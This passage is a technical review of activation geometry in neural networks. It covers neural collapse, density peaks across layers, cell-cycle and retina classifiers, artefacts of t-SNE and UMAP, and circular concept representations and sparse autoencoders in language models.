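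A simpler ratio, which counts every direction, avoids the problem. It divides the average squared distance of activations from their class mean by the average squared distance of the class means from the global mean. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) uses this ratio and reports that on some datasets, including CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, it did not come close to zero even for training images.

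### New images and earlier layers

The explanation above applies to training images, whose labels enter the loss. Hui and colleagues asked whether new images of the same kind also end up at the class means. They thought this unlikely, because the network would have to map a continuous distribution to a handful of points. This is impossible if the images form a connected set, because a network cannot split such a set. If the images form disconnected sets, the network could do it only by giving every image in a set exactly the same activation vector.

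Hui and colleagues trained ResNets, DenseNets and VGG networks, the same three families that Papyan and colleagues used, on five datasets until the training loss was almost zero. The spread of the test images never became negligible and stayed far above that of the training images. On CIFAR-10 they also tried a looser criterion that lets test images gather around any of the ten points, even the wrong one, but the test images failed this too. When they enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the test classes became more compact and the training classes less compact. A tight cluster of training images is therefore a poor guide to how widely new images of the same class will spread.

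Galanti, György and Hutter reported in 2021 that collapse carries over to test images and even to new classes. Hui and colleagues reply that collapse should occur at any fixed number of training images, and that the earlier work did not show this.

The nearest-mean rule holds better on new images. Papyan and colleagues found that the classifier's decisions came to match the class with the nearest training mean for almost all test images. New images thus scatter around the class means but mostly stay on the right side of the boundaries. These wider clusters are the ones that matter for anomaly detection, because the normal inputs a detector receives in use are new images.

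Papyan and colleagues also reported that test accuracy improved during the terminal phase, by a median of 0.35 percentage points, although it fell from 65.0% to 62.4% for a DenseNet on ImageNet. Hui and colleagues found clearer harm when they reused networks for a finer task. They trained a network to separate animals from objects in CIFAR-10, saved it at several stages, and trained each copy further to distinguish eight of the original classes. The more compact the two groups had become, the less accurate the copy was. Contraction would have this effect if it removes differences within a group, such as those between cats and frogs.

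There is little evidence about earlier layers. Hui and colleagues trained a small network with three hidden layers on 1,000 MNIST images. Each class's activations contracted first and most in the last hidden layer, and least in the first. They call this result preliminary, and they could not tell whether the earlier layers would eventually collapse or level off.

### Shorter training, transformers and self-supervised models

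Many networks in use never reach the regime that Papyan and colleagues studied. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked the covariance ratio in a ResNet-50 on photographs of birds and faces, and in BERT, a language model, on two text datasets. Neither model showed strong evidence of collapse on any dataset within the standard number of training steps.

Vision transformers, the main alternative to convolutional networks, cut an image into patches and let each patch exchange information with all the others. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026), a small vision transformer trained on MNIST took over 400 epochs (passes through the training data) to bring the ratio below 0.05. The ratio then levelled off between 0.015 and 0.021 and did not fall below the threshold of 0.01 within 800 epochs. With ten evenly spaced classes, a ratio of 0.018 means that the standard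 deviation within a class is about 5% of the distance between the class mean and the global mean, in each of the nine directions included in the ratio. The classes were compact by ordinary standards, though MNIST is the easiest dataset on which to achieve this.

Users usually take large vision transformers already trained on another, larger dataset and fine-tune them on their own images. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared such transformers with VGG networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two related datasets. The VGG networks were close to collapse and the transformers less so, and this difference helped predict which detectors worked. The two groups differ in both architecture and training, so either or both could explain the difference. Claros-Olivares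 and Brockmeier suggest that the transformers retain variation from their earlier training. The MNIST result fits this, because a transformer without earlier training came close to collapse.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) studied a broader range of pretrained vision models in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, with ImageNet as the normal data. Class compactness and local intrinsic dimension varied between models, depending on the pretraining data and the fine-tuning. The researchers did not measure neural collapse itself, but these properties would vary little between models if the classes had fully collapsed.

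Self-supervised models learn from images without class labels, for example by giving similar activations to two crops of the same photograph. Their loss doesn't directly pull the activations of a class together. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) therefore proposes a weaker property, that activations within a class vary little along the directions that matter for telling classes apart. A class could then be a long, thin surface that looks like a dot when viewed along its length. The cluster and manifold descriptions can both be accurate, for different directions of the same cloud of activations.

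*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* argues that the data do not support neural collapse in either deep networks or the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. This claim is too strong for training images late in training, where Papyan and colleagues and Hui and colleagues both measured substantial contraction. It agrees better with the results for test images and for training of ordinary length.

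### Merged and split labels

If labels alone determined the final activations, two kinds of image with the same label would become indistinguishable. Yang and colleagues tested this by changing the labels of CIFAR-10. In one version they merged the ten classes into five arbitrary pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs. In another they split each class randomly in half, giving 20 labels. They trained a ResNet-18 on each version and computed the average squared distance between the activations of every pair of original classes.

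In both versions, the activations had begun to cluster by the ten original classes after 20 epochs. Aeroplanes were then closer to each other than to dogs, although the two shared a label, and the random halves of one class still lay together. The given labels took effect later. By epoch 350, the merged pairs had formed five compact clusters with evenly spaced means, as neural collapse predicts, and the random halves had moved apart. Even so, aeroplanes were still closer to each other than to dogs, and two halves of one class were still closer to each other than to the rest. Training on the merged labels for 1,000 epochs did not remove the difference between the original classes.

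Yang and colleagues tried to recover the ten original classes from the activations of the network trained on five labels. They reduced the activations to two dimensions with *t-SNE*, a method that keeps close neighbours together, and used a clustering algorithm to divide each merged class in two. They then used the resulting ten groups as labels to train a new linear classifier on the same activations. It classified more than 93% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten true labels. An artefact of t-SNE, which can show gaps that the original data lack, would not match the hidden classes. Dividing each merged class at random would have given an accuracy of only about 50%.

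Classes that share a label are easier to separate when their images are very different, as with aeroplanes and dogs. When Yang and colleagues used the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100, which combine similar classes, the classes within each group were less distinct. Bicycles and motorcycles overlapped but stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains, and crabs overlapped with lobsters. Classes separated much better in random groups.

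The finer structure appeared in ResNets and DenseNets but not in VGG networks, and some settings of the learning rate and weight decay made it stronger. Yang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer keeps two Gaussian clusters with the same label apart, but their proof uses a simplified loss and covers only a limited number of training steps. It is therefore still unknown whether the structure would vanish after unlimited training.

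These experiments show that normal data with a single label can form several clusters, even after the class appears to have collapsed. A single Gaussian fitted to the "aeroplane or dog" class has its highest density between the two clusters, where few activations fall.

### Density peaks from layer to layer

Most of the clustering happens close to the output, at least in networks trained on ImageNet. Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, passed 90,000 training images from 300 ImageNet classes through a 152-layer ResNet and looked for density peaks at many of the layers. Their method uses no labels and estimates the density around each point from its nearest neighbours. It counts a point as a peak if its density is higher than that of all its neighbours, and assigns every other point to the same peak as its nearest denser neighbour. It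 then merges two peaks if the density at the *saddle*, the densest point on the border between them, is not clearly lower than at the peaks. With 30 neighbours and a threshold of one standard error, a peak has to be about twice as dense as the saddle to count as separate.

| Layer | Density peaks |
|---|---|
| 0 (pixels) | Two large peaks, roughly light and dark images |
| 34 | One peak |
| 97 | Two large peaks, mainly animals and mainly artefacts |
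| 142 | The same two peaks, with 97% of the images |
| 145 | Groups of related classes, such as spiders or four-wheeled vehicles |
| 148 | Many more peaks, some of them for a single class |
| 152 | About one peak per class |

The first 34 layers thus remove a division by brightness that doesn't help classification, and clusters by content form afterwards. These clusters separated animals from artefacts only loosely. The adjusted Rand index reached 0.22 (1 is a perfect match between two groupings, and a random grouping scores about 0). For two groups of equal size, this corresponds to about 73% of the images being in the right group.

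In the final step, the share of an image's 30 nearest neighbours that belonged to its own class rose abruptly, from 10% at layer 142 to 72% ten layers later. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) gives a longer account of the same analysis, so it is not an independent test.

These are peaks in density, and the support may or may not be connected. They also lack the perfectly symmetric arrangement of neural collapse. In the last layer, Doimo and colleagues found that denser saddles joined the peaks of similar dog breeds than those of unrelated animals, and a tree built from the saddles between all the animal classes closely resembled a biological taxonomy. This is compatible with neural collapse if the networks, which Doimo and colleagues downloaded already trained, had not reached the terminal phase of training, or if the class means are evenly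 spaced but the sparse outer parts of similar classes overlap.

Six ResNet and VGG networks of different depths all showed the late, steep rise on ImageNet in the share of an image's nearest neighbours that had its label. The rise was gradual on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST digits that Doimo and colleagues had shrunk and moved to random positions. On ordinary MNIST, about 78% of an image's nearest neighbours already shared its label in the raw pixels.

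## Cell and retina images: discrete labels, continuous activations

Many class labels, unlike "cat" and "lorry", mark stages of a gradual process, such as a cell's growth or a disease's progression from mild to severe. A classifier trained on such labels could pull the activations for each stage towards a single point, as in neural collapse, or arrange them all along a continuous path. The outcome depends largely on how certain the labels are.

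### Seven stages of the cell cycle

Eulenberg, Köhler and colleagues (2017), in *Reconstructing cell cycle and disease progression using deep learning*, trained a convolutional network on images of 32,266 Jurkat cells, a line of human immune cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory. Each cell had two microscope images, one of the light that passed through it and one of the light it scattered. A cell spends most of its life in *interphase*, when it grows (the G1 stage), copies its DNA (S) and prepares to divide (G2). It then divides in four stages, called prophase, metaphase, anaphase and telophase. The network learned from these seven labels without any information about their order.

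The network's last layer produces 336 numbers for each cell. Eulenberg and colleagues used t-SNE to plot these activation vectors for cells held out of training. The cells formed a long cylinder, with the stages in chronological order along its length. Only five of the seven stages are visible in the plot, because very few cells were in anaphase or telophase.

They then coloured the interphase cells by DNA content, which doubles between G1 and G2, and found that it changed along the length of the cylinder. Some agreement was expected, since biologists had used a DNA stain to assign the labels. But DNA content is a finer measure than three labels, so the match suggests that the network also ordered cells within a stage. Eulenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a little of the stain's light may have leaked into the input images, which would have made this ordering easier.

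With the three interphase stages merged into one class, the network classified 98.73% of the cells correctly, only slightly more than the 97.78% it would have scored by always answering "interphase". With all seven stages kept separate, its accuracy was 79.40%. Most of the additional errors are presumably confusions between G1, S and G2, which people can hardly tell apart by eye either.

### Dead cells and diseased eyes

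The plots also showed a small group of cells separate from the cylinder. It included cells from all three interphase stages, so the stage labels cannot have defined it. Randomly chosen cells from the group had broken walls and outgrowths, which Eulenberg and colleagues took as signs of dead cells. Software had removed abnormal cells from the dataset before training but missed these. One activation space can contain both a continuum and a separate cluster, and here the cluster consists of anomalies.

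Eulenberg and colleagues repeated the analysis on 30,000 retina photographs, graded as healthy or as showing mild, medium or severe diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The network again had no information about the order of the grades. In a t-SNE plot of 8,000 validation photographs, the grades appeared in order of severity, and only neighbouring grades overlapped.

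Somewhat fewer points lay between the healthy and mild grades. Eulenberg and colleagues argue that this is because healthy and mild overlap less than the diseased grades overlap with each other, not because there were too few photographs of early disease.

### How uncertain labels produce a line

Eulenberg and colleagues explain the correct order by the similarity of neighbouring stages. One can derive a more exact version from the cross-entropy loss. Take two stages, and let *p* be the probability that an image with a given appearance has the later label. Let *s* be the network's score for the later stage minus its score for the earlier one. The average loss for such images is

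$$L(s)=p\,\log(1+e^{-s})+(1-p)\,\log(1+e^{s})$$

The slope of this function is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)) − *p*, which equals zero when

$$s=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This quantity is the *log-odds* of the later label. It is 0 when both labels are equally likely, 2.2 when *p* is 0.9, and 4.6 when *p* is 0.99. The score difference is also a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, so the log-odds determine how far an activation vector should lie along one direction. If *p* rises gradually from 0 to 1 during the process, the activations spread along that direction in the order of the process.

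When every image has an unambiguous label, *p* is 0 or 1 and the log-odds are infinite, so the activations for the two stages keep moving apart, as in neural collapse. This can happen even when the images form a continuum. For example, if biologists divided cells at an exact DNA content and the images showed that content perfectly, *p* would jump from 0 to 1 at the threshold, and few activations would remain in between.

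The same argument applies to every pair of stages when there are more than two. If there are three stages and only neighbours overlap, the probabilities run from (1, 0, 0) through (½, ½, 0) to (0, 1, 0), and then through (0, ½, ½) to (0, 0, 1). The network can therefore recover the order of the stages from the overlaps alone.

The loss depends only on differences between the seven stage scores, so it constrains the activations along at most six of the layer's 336 dimensions. Dead cells can form a cluster along the other 330 without any change in their stage scores.

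The log-odds could also explain the sparse zone in the retina plot, because a sharper boundary between two grades spreads the photographs near it over a longer distance. Suppose the 8,000 photographs cover the course of the disease evenly. If *p* rises from 1% to 99% over a fifth of the course, 1,600 photographs fill the range of score differences from −4.6 to 4.6. If it rises over a twentieth of the course, only 400 do, and the range looks four times as sparse. So Eulenberg and colleagues may be right, but a real shortage of early cases would produce the same zone, and the plot doesn't show which explanation is correct.

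The derivation treats *p* as a property of all images with the same appearance, but each training image has only one label. A network that memorises its labels can assign extreme log-odds even to ambiguous training images, so only held-out images give a fair test. Log-odds also measure uncertainty about the label, which can have causes other than an intermediate stage. For example, a badly blurred photograph of a healthy eye might score halfway between two grades.

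### A loop from four classes

The cylinder of Jurkat cells has two ends, although each cell that divides starts the cycle again. Rappez, Rakhlin and colleagues (2020) obtained a closed loop in *DeepCycle reconstructs a cyclic cell cycle trajectory from unsegmented cell images*. They photographed a line of dog kidney cells every ten minutes for 33 hours, which gave 2.6 million images of single cells. The cells carried two fluorescent markers whose brightness rises and falls during the cycle. Rappez and colleagues divided the plane of the two brightness values into four regions with about the same number of cells and used the regions as labels to train a network. The network's input was an ordinary image and a DNA stain, without either marker.

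They then reduced the network's four scores to two dimensions with *UMAP*, a plotting method similar to t-SNE, and the cells formed a ring. We would expect this from the log-odds, because the four classes are pieces of one continuous plane, the network is uncertain near the borders between them, and a dividing cell returns to the region where it started. The ring therefore partly reflects how Rappez and colleagues made the labels.

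To test the ring, they fitted a closed path to it and compared positions along the path with real time, using 50 cells that they had tracked through a whole cycle and kept out of training. The Spearman correlation and Kendall's tau, which both measure how well two orderings agree, were 0.97 and 0.89.

These values show that the network predicts a cell's progress very well, but they are poor evidence that the activations form a continuous shape. If the activations formed only four points, and each cell spent a quarter of the cycle at each one in the right order, the Spearman correlation would still be 0.97 and Kendall's tau would be 0.87.

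### Tracks through time

Time-lapse recordings allow a more direct test. A cell changes little from one frame to the next, so in a continuous representation its activation vector should move only a short distance. For *A deep learning approach for time-consistent cell cycle phase prediction*, Bonte, Pourcelot and colleagues (2025) photographed HeLa cells, a human cancer cell line, every 20 minutes for 40 hours. They labelled 636,304 images of cell nuclei as G1, S or G2/M (G2 and division combined).

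They measured continuity with a retrieval score, the share of cases in which the nearest activation vector in a batch belongs to the same nucleus one frame earlier or later. The calculation uses the full activation vectors, so no plotting method can distort it. Their own model, CC-VAE, is a variational autoencoder also trained to predict the brightness of two cell-cycle markers and to give similar codes to consecutive frames of the same nucleus.

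| Model | Retrieval score | Accuracy on three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.911 | 52.6% |
| Network trained on ImageNet | 0.790 | 63.5% |
| Convolutional network trained on the stage labels | 0.805 | 83.6% |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.957 | 69.7% |
| The same, with the marker task | 0.963 | 81.9% |
| CC-VAE, with both tasks | 0.989 | 82.4% |

The network trained on stage labels was the most accurate, but its retrieval score was low, and the tracks of single nuclei swung from one end of its activation space to the other. Bonte and colleagues conclude that such a network fails to capture the cycle's continuous progress. CC-VAE's training rewarded almost exactly what the retrieval score measures, so its high score is not a discovery about cells.

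The low retrieval score is weaker evidence against the label-trained network than it seems. Bonte and colleagues describe this network as starting from ImageNet weights, which scored 0.790 on their own, though they also call it "trained from scratch". If it did start from those weights, the stage labels did not cause the low score.

A model also scores higher if it can tell individual nuclei apart. A network that represented only a cell's progress through the cycle, even perfectly smoothly, would give nearly the same vector to all nuclei at the same point, so it would often retrieve the wrong one. The swinging tracks are better evidence of jumps, unless the plotting method produced the swings.

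CC-VAE's classification errors fit the log-odds account. Of these errors, 97.5% confused S with G1 or G2/M, and only 2.5% confused G1 with G2/M. G1 and G2/M are also neighbours, because a cell passes from G2/M to G1 when it divides, but division changes the nucleus abruptly. A ring of activations may therefore be thin or broken at that point, even if a plot shows it closed.

### Patients between two diagnoses

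A classifier trained without a middle stage can also show where that stage falls. In *Two-Dimensional Latent Space Manifold of Brain Connectomes*, Bayır, Yüksel Dal and colleagues (2025) studied 88 people: 24 with memory complaints but normal test results, 46 with mild cognitive impairment and 18 with early Alzheimer's dementia. They used MRI scans to map the nerve-fibre connections between each person's brain regions, then trained a network to tell the first group from the third. When they passed the middle group's maps through the network, most landed between the other two groups.

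Bayır and colleagues plotted the activations with *principal component analysis* (PCA), which projects data onto the plane that preserves the most variance. The plane preserved 99% of it, so distances in the plot are close to those in the original 64 dimensions, and the study provides evidence about geometry.

The meaning of the intermediate position is less clear. A network trained to separate two groups places every brain relative to both, so a brain it cannot classify may land in the middle even if the disease is not at an intermediate stage. The plot also mixes people from the training set with people the network had never seen. If training pushed the training cases towards the ends, a new patient with dementia might also land nearer the middle. Random brain maps with a similar number of connections produced no separation, which suggests that the network does not easily memorise its cases.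 Keeping some people from the two outer groups out of training would be a better check.

In a second experiment, Bayır and colleagues trained the network to separate dementia from mild impairment. The activations for people with only complaints fell among those for people with mild impairment. If the activations followed the order of decline, they should have fallen beyond the mild impairment group, farther from dementia.

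The evidence for prediction is stronger. Given a random patient with dementia and a random person with complaints only, the network ranked the two correctly 93% of the time. This fell to 81% when the second person had mild impairment. The network was much worse at separating complaints from mild impairment, which may be why those two groups mixed.

### Gaps that t-SNE and UMAP create or hide

The cylinder, the retina plot and the ring all come from t-SNE or UMAP, and both methods can change the apparent shape of data. t-SNE first converts the distance *d_ij* between points *i* and *j* into a similarity:

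$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

t-SNE then arranges the points on the page so that their similarities there match the original similarities as closely as possible. Similarity on the page falls off more slowly with distance. The width σ_i varies so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, usually 30, whether its region is sparse or crowded. The plot is therefore a poor guide to density. According to *Manifold learning* (2023), t-SNE's tendency to find clusters comes partly from how it chooses neighbours.

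The formula also removes information about how strong the clusters are. Adding a constant to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the similarities stay the same. For example, if points in two clusters lie 1 apart within a cluster and 2 apart across clusters, the squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 100 to both gives distances of 10.05 and 10.20. The clusters have almost vanished, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same plot.

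Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) used this property in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* to prove that any clustered t-SNE plot can also come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters. They built such a dataset from measurements of 2,638 blood cells, and its t-SNE plot was almost indistinguishable from that of the original data. UMAP also drew similar clusters for both datasets. The property can also be useful. Random noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, so t-SNE may reveal real clusters that the noise has obscured.

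t-SNE can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussians in 2,000 dimensions and added one more point at the mean of the data. The new point was the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the plot. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) describes many other datasets whose clusters t-SNE failed to show, whatever the settings. There is a guarantee for easier cases, since *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018) proves that t-SNE does separate clusters that are far enough apart.

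Whether a t-SNE or UMAP plot looks continuous also depends on the balance between the attraction of neighbouring points and the repulsion between all points. Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020), in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, generated 20 Gaussian clusters in a row, each six standard deviations from the next. Standard t-SNE showed 20 separate clusters but did not preserve their order. With 30 times the attraction, it produced a line in which the clusters were almost invisible.

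UMAP resembles t-SNE with about four times the normal attraction. On MNIST, that much attraction shrank the clusters and widened the gaps between most of them, but brought similar digits such as 4, 7 and 9 together. Böhm and colleagues found that 34% of a point's 15 nearest neighbours in the original MNIST data were still among its nearest neighbours in the plot with standard t-SNE, compared with 12% with four times the attraction.

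Standard t-SNE tends to break up continuous data, so the unbroken cylinder of Jurkat cells is fair evidence of continuity. The ring from DeepCycle is weaker evidence, because UMAP's stronger attraction tends to produce connected paths. Photographs of the dead cells confirm that they are a real group, but the group's distance from the cylinder in the plot means little.

Other anomalies could be hidden inside the cylinder. Bergam and colleagues ran t-SNE on 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent. It mixed the fraudulent records with the rest, while PCA kept most of the fraudulent ones separate.

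### Silhouette scores for recordings from the brain

Researchers often support a claim of clusters with a *silhouette score*. For each point, let *a* be the average distance to the other points in its own cluster, and *b* the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The silhouette score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

averaged over all points. Compact, distant clusters score close to 1, and overlapping ones score around 0. In the example of two clusters above, adding 100 to the squared distances lowers the score from 0.5 to about 0.015.

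Ma, Rizzoglio and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised, piecewise linear decoding enables an accurate prediction of muscle activity*, analyzed recordings from electrodes in the motor cortex of two monkeys that performed six grasping tasks. They reduced the recordings to 12 dimensions with PCA and, separately, with UMAP, then fitted Gaussian clusters to each result. The silhouette score was about 0.2 after PCA, for any number of clusters, and between 0.4 and 0.6 after UMAP.

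Ma and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the activity lies on a curved manifold, which UMAP can capture and PCA cannot. But UMAP also tends to compact clusters and widen the space between them, which would raise the score even if the manifold were flat. And PCA discarded about a quarter of the variance, which may have contained some of the separation.

Even a silhouette score of 0.6 does not establish a gap between groups, because the score compares the distance between groups with their size and does not measure whether the space between them is empty. An evenly covered line cut into two halves scores 0.63, because most points are much closer on average to their own half than to the other, although Ma and colleagues write that uniformly distributed points would score 0. The same line cut into eight equal pieces scores 0.54, and eight was the best number of clusters for one of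 the monkeys.

A gap in these recordings might also come from the choice of data. Ma and colleagues joined 1.5-second excerpts around each grasp, which left out most of the activity between tasks.

### Checks in the original space

A simple way to look for a gap without t-SNE or UMAP would be to plot a histogram of the score difference between two neighbouring stages for held-out images. This difference gives each image's position along one direction of the activation space. A deep dip near zero would mean that few activations lie between the two stages along this direction.

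Several experts could label the same images to help interpret the histogram. If their votes split evenly on the images near zero, the network has learned the uncertainty of the labels. If the experts agree on those images, the network's uncertainty has another cause, such as too little training data.

A histogram along one direction can miss a gap in another, such as the one around the dead cells. The density-peak method that Doimo and colleagues applied to ImageNet uses all directions. On the retina activations, it would measure how sparse the zone between healthy and mild is by comparing the density at the saddle with the density at the two peaks.

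Varying the interval between time-lapse frames can test whether a nucleus's activation vector moves smoothly or jumps between clusters. If it moves smoothly, it covers less distance between frames as the interval shortens, until noise in the images accounts for the remaining distance. If it jumps, a shorter interval means that fewer pairs of consecutive frames contain a jump, but the jumps don't get smaller. Bonte and colleagues have published their images, which include 15,026 tracks of single nuclei, so other researchers could run this test on a network trained only on stage labels.

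## Concepts that language models lay out along curves

The cell and retina networks learned from labels for the stages of a single process. A language model learns only to predict the next token in ordinary text, which involves thousands of concepts. Since 2024, several groups have found concepts in these models that lie on circles and other curves, whereas most research has assumed that each concept corresponds to one direction in activation space. As with the ring of dog kidney cells, the question is whether activations fill the curve or gather at a few points on it.

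### One direction per concept

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write the usual view, the *linear representation hypothesis*, as

$$h(x)\approx\sum_j \rho_j(x)\,w_j$$

Here *h*(*x*) is the activation vector for a text *x*, *w_j* is a fixed direction for concept *j*, and ρ_j(*x*) measures how much the concept applies. For a French text about dogs, the vector is roughly the sum of the French direction, the dog direction and the directions of any other concepts that apply. Researchers have found such directions for the language of a text, the truth of a statement and the longitude of a place. A model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, because few concepts apply to any one text and small overlaps between their directions do little harm.

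In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) asked whether some concepts need several dimensions at once. Because a concept with two coordinates may just be two simpler concepts side by side, they call a representation *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude are reducible because they are roughly independent, and dog breeds are reducible because a dog has only one breed at a time. A ring is not reducible, because its coordinates depend on each other however one rotates it. For example, if the horizontal coordinate of a point on a ring of radius 1 is 0, the vertical one must be 1 or −1, and if the horizontal coordinate is 1, the vertical one must be 0.

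### Days of the week on a circle

Engels and colleagues used *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) to find such representations. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. The researchers grouped the dictionary entries for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by how similar their directions were, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. One group produced the days of the week in calendar order around a circle, and two others did the same for months and for the years of the 20th century. Among 1,000 groups, these ranked 9th (days), 28th (months) and 15th (years) on a combined measure of irreducibility. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a larger model.

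A model may not use a circle that appears in a plot of its activations, so the researchers tested this with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 such prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then replaced the starting day's position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 prompts correctly, about as many as expected from guessing, so a model can have a circular arrangement without being able to calculate with it.

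These experiments show that two larger models use a two-dimensional arrangement of the days of the week, but the results don't require the models to represent any points between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the days sit at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them.

Word statistics alone can produce such an arrangement. Prieto and colleagues recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of a collection of Wikipedia articles, ignoring word order. When they applied PCA to the twelve month words, the months formed a ring. The reason is that neighbouring months tend to occur in the same passages. Suppose the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year and falls with that distance. The principal components of such data are waves around the year. Apart from a constant component that all months share,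 the slowest waves explain the most variance, and they place month *j* at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi j}{12}\right)$$

which is a point on a circle. Twelve separate words can therefore form a ring without any continuous variable to connect them.

### Age, temperature and colour

Concepts with many intermediate values are better candidates for a continuous curve. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied several such concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote a template for each concept, filled in different values and recorded the last token's activation at layer 19, a vector of 4,096 numbers.

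| Concept | Template | Number of prompts | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | "Today it's [number] degrees Fahrenheit outside" | 150 | Line |
| Age | "They are [number] years old." | 99 | Line |
| Colour | "The hex code [code] is for the color" | About 900 | Bowl-shaped surface |
| Day | "It's [time] on [day]" | 420 | Circle |
| Year | "The date is [year]" | 199 | Helix |

A hex code is a string of characters that specifies a colour on a web page. In PCA plots, similar values lay close together, along lines that were often bent. The colours formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl and lightness along another dimension.

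Bhalla and colleagues then tested whether these arrangements affect the model's output. They divided each range into 5 to 10 bins, averaged the activations in each bin to get its *centroid*, and placed evenly spaced points on the straight line between neighbouring centroids. They *steered* the model by shifting one prompt's activation vector to match each of these points, and recorded the probabilities of selected next words. For temperature, the prompt continued with ", which is", and the words ranged from "freezing" to "burning". The probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected order.

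The order of the words is good evidence that the model uses the arrangement. The smoothness is weaker evidence, because a network's output changes continuously as the activation vector moves along any line, even one that joins two tight clusters with nothing between them. A more informative test is whether equal steps produce roughly equal changes in the output or most of the change happens in a short stretch near the middle.

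The templates may also contribute to the tidy curves. The 150 temperature prompts differ only in one number, so almost all the variation in their activations has to come from it. A useful control would put the same numbers into a sentence about something else, such as unread messages. If the curve stayed the same, it would represent numbers in general rather than temperature.

Bhalla and colleagues write that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope". They use it for curved, low-dimensional structures, whether or not those structures meet the strict definition.

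### Activations as sums of positions

A sentence can mention a day, a temperature and a person's age together. Bhalla and colleagues therefore extend the linear hypothesis to an *additive mixture of manifolds*:

$$x=\sum_{i\in S} f_i(m_i),\qquad m_i\in\mathcal{M}_i$$

The set *S* contains the few concepts that are active in the text. For each concept, *m_i* is a position on its manifold, and *f_i* maps that position into activation space. If every manifold is a ray, the formula reduces to the linear hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues offer the formula as a model to reason with, not as an established fact about networks.

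Suppose a text mentions only a day and a temperature. If the temperature stays fixed and the day varies, the activation vectors form a shifted copy of the day ring. If both vary, the vectors form a two-dimensional surface. Activations for texts about age and colour lie on another surface, which has more dimensions because colour alone has at least two. The full set of activations is made up of a vast number of such surfaces, one for each combination of concepts.

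In the additive model, each vector combines positions on several manifolds, whereas in the union of manifolds that Brown and colleagues proposed for images, each image lies on only one. A vector in the additive model is therefore neither a point on one concept's manifold nor a member of one cluster. Two texts about Monday can have vectors that are far apart because the texts differ in every other way, which makes it harder to detect anomalies by measuring distances between whole vectors.

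Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) provide evidence for this additive picture in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They took 32,799 excerpts of web text that ended in a day of the week and projected Llama 3.1 8B's activations for the final word onto the plane of the ring. The vectors for one day had a typical scatter of 0.65 times the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart, so the days overlapped heavily. For each excerpt, they then replaced the day with each of the other six and subtracted the mean of the seven resulting vectors, which removes whatever the context adds to all seven days. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven distinct clusters appeared.

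The subtraction removed about 87% of the scatter, measured as variance. If the seven shifts in each context had been unrelated, it would have removed only about a seventh. Most of the scatter therefore came from what the context contributes regardless of the day. A cloud that looks continuous can thus contain a clustered component that is not visible in plots of the whole vectors.

### How a sparse autoencoder represents a curve

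An SAE computes a list of coefficients *z* from an activation vector *x* and multiplies it by a dictionary *D*, whose rows are directions of length one. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-zD\rVert^2+\lambda R(z),\qquad z=\mathrm{ReLU}(xW)$$

*R* is a penalty that keeps most coefficients at zero, and the ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero. Some versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit *k* on the number of active entries. Each entry is a single direction, so an SAE can represent a curve only with a group of entries.

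Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways that entries can represent a curve. In *capture*, a small fixed group of entries rebuilds every point on the curve. The group should be no larger than the dimension of the flat space that contains the curve, which is two for a circle. In *tiling*, many entries are each active on their own short stretch of the curve. They call tiling with almost no overlap *shattering*. In *dilution*, several redundant entries are active at each point, and these groups overlap and change along the curve.

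One can distinguish the three by which entries are active together. Captured entries are active together, and shattered entries are not. Among diluted entries, some pairs are active together and others exclude each other. All three can reconstruct the activations accurately, so one can't tell from a low reconstruction error which one an SAE has learned.

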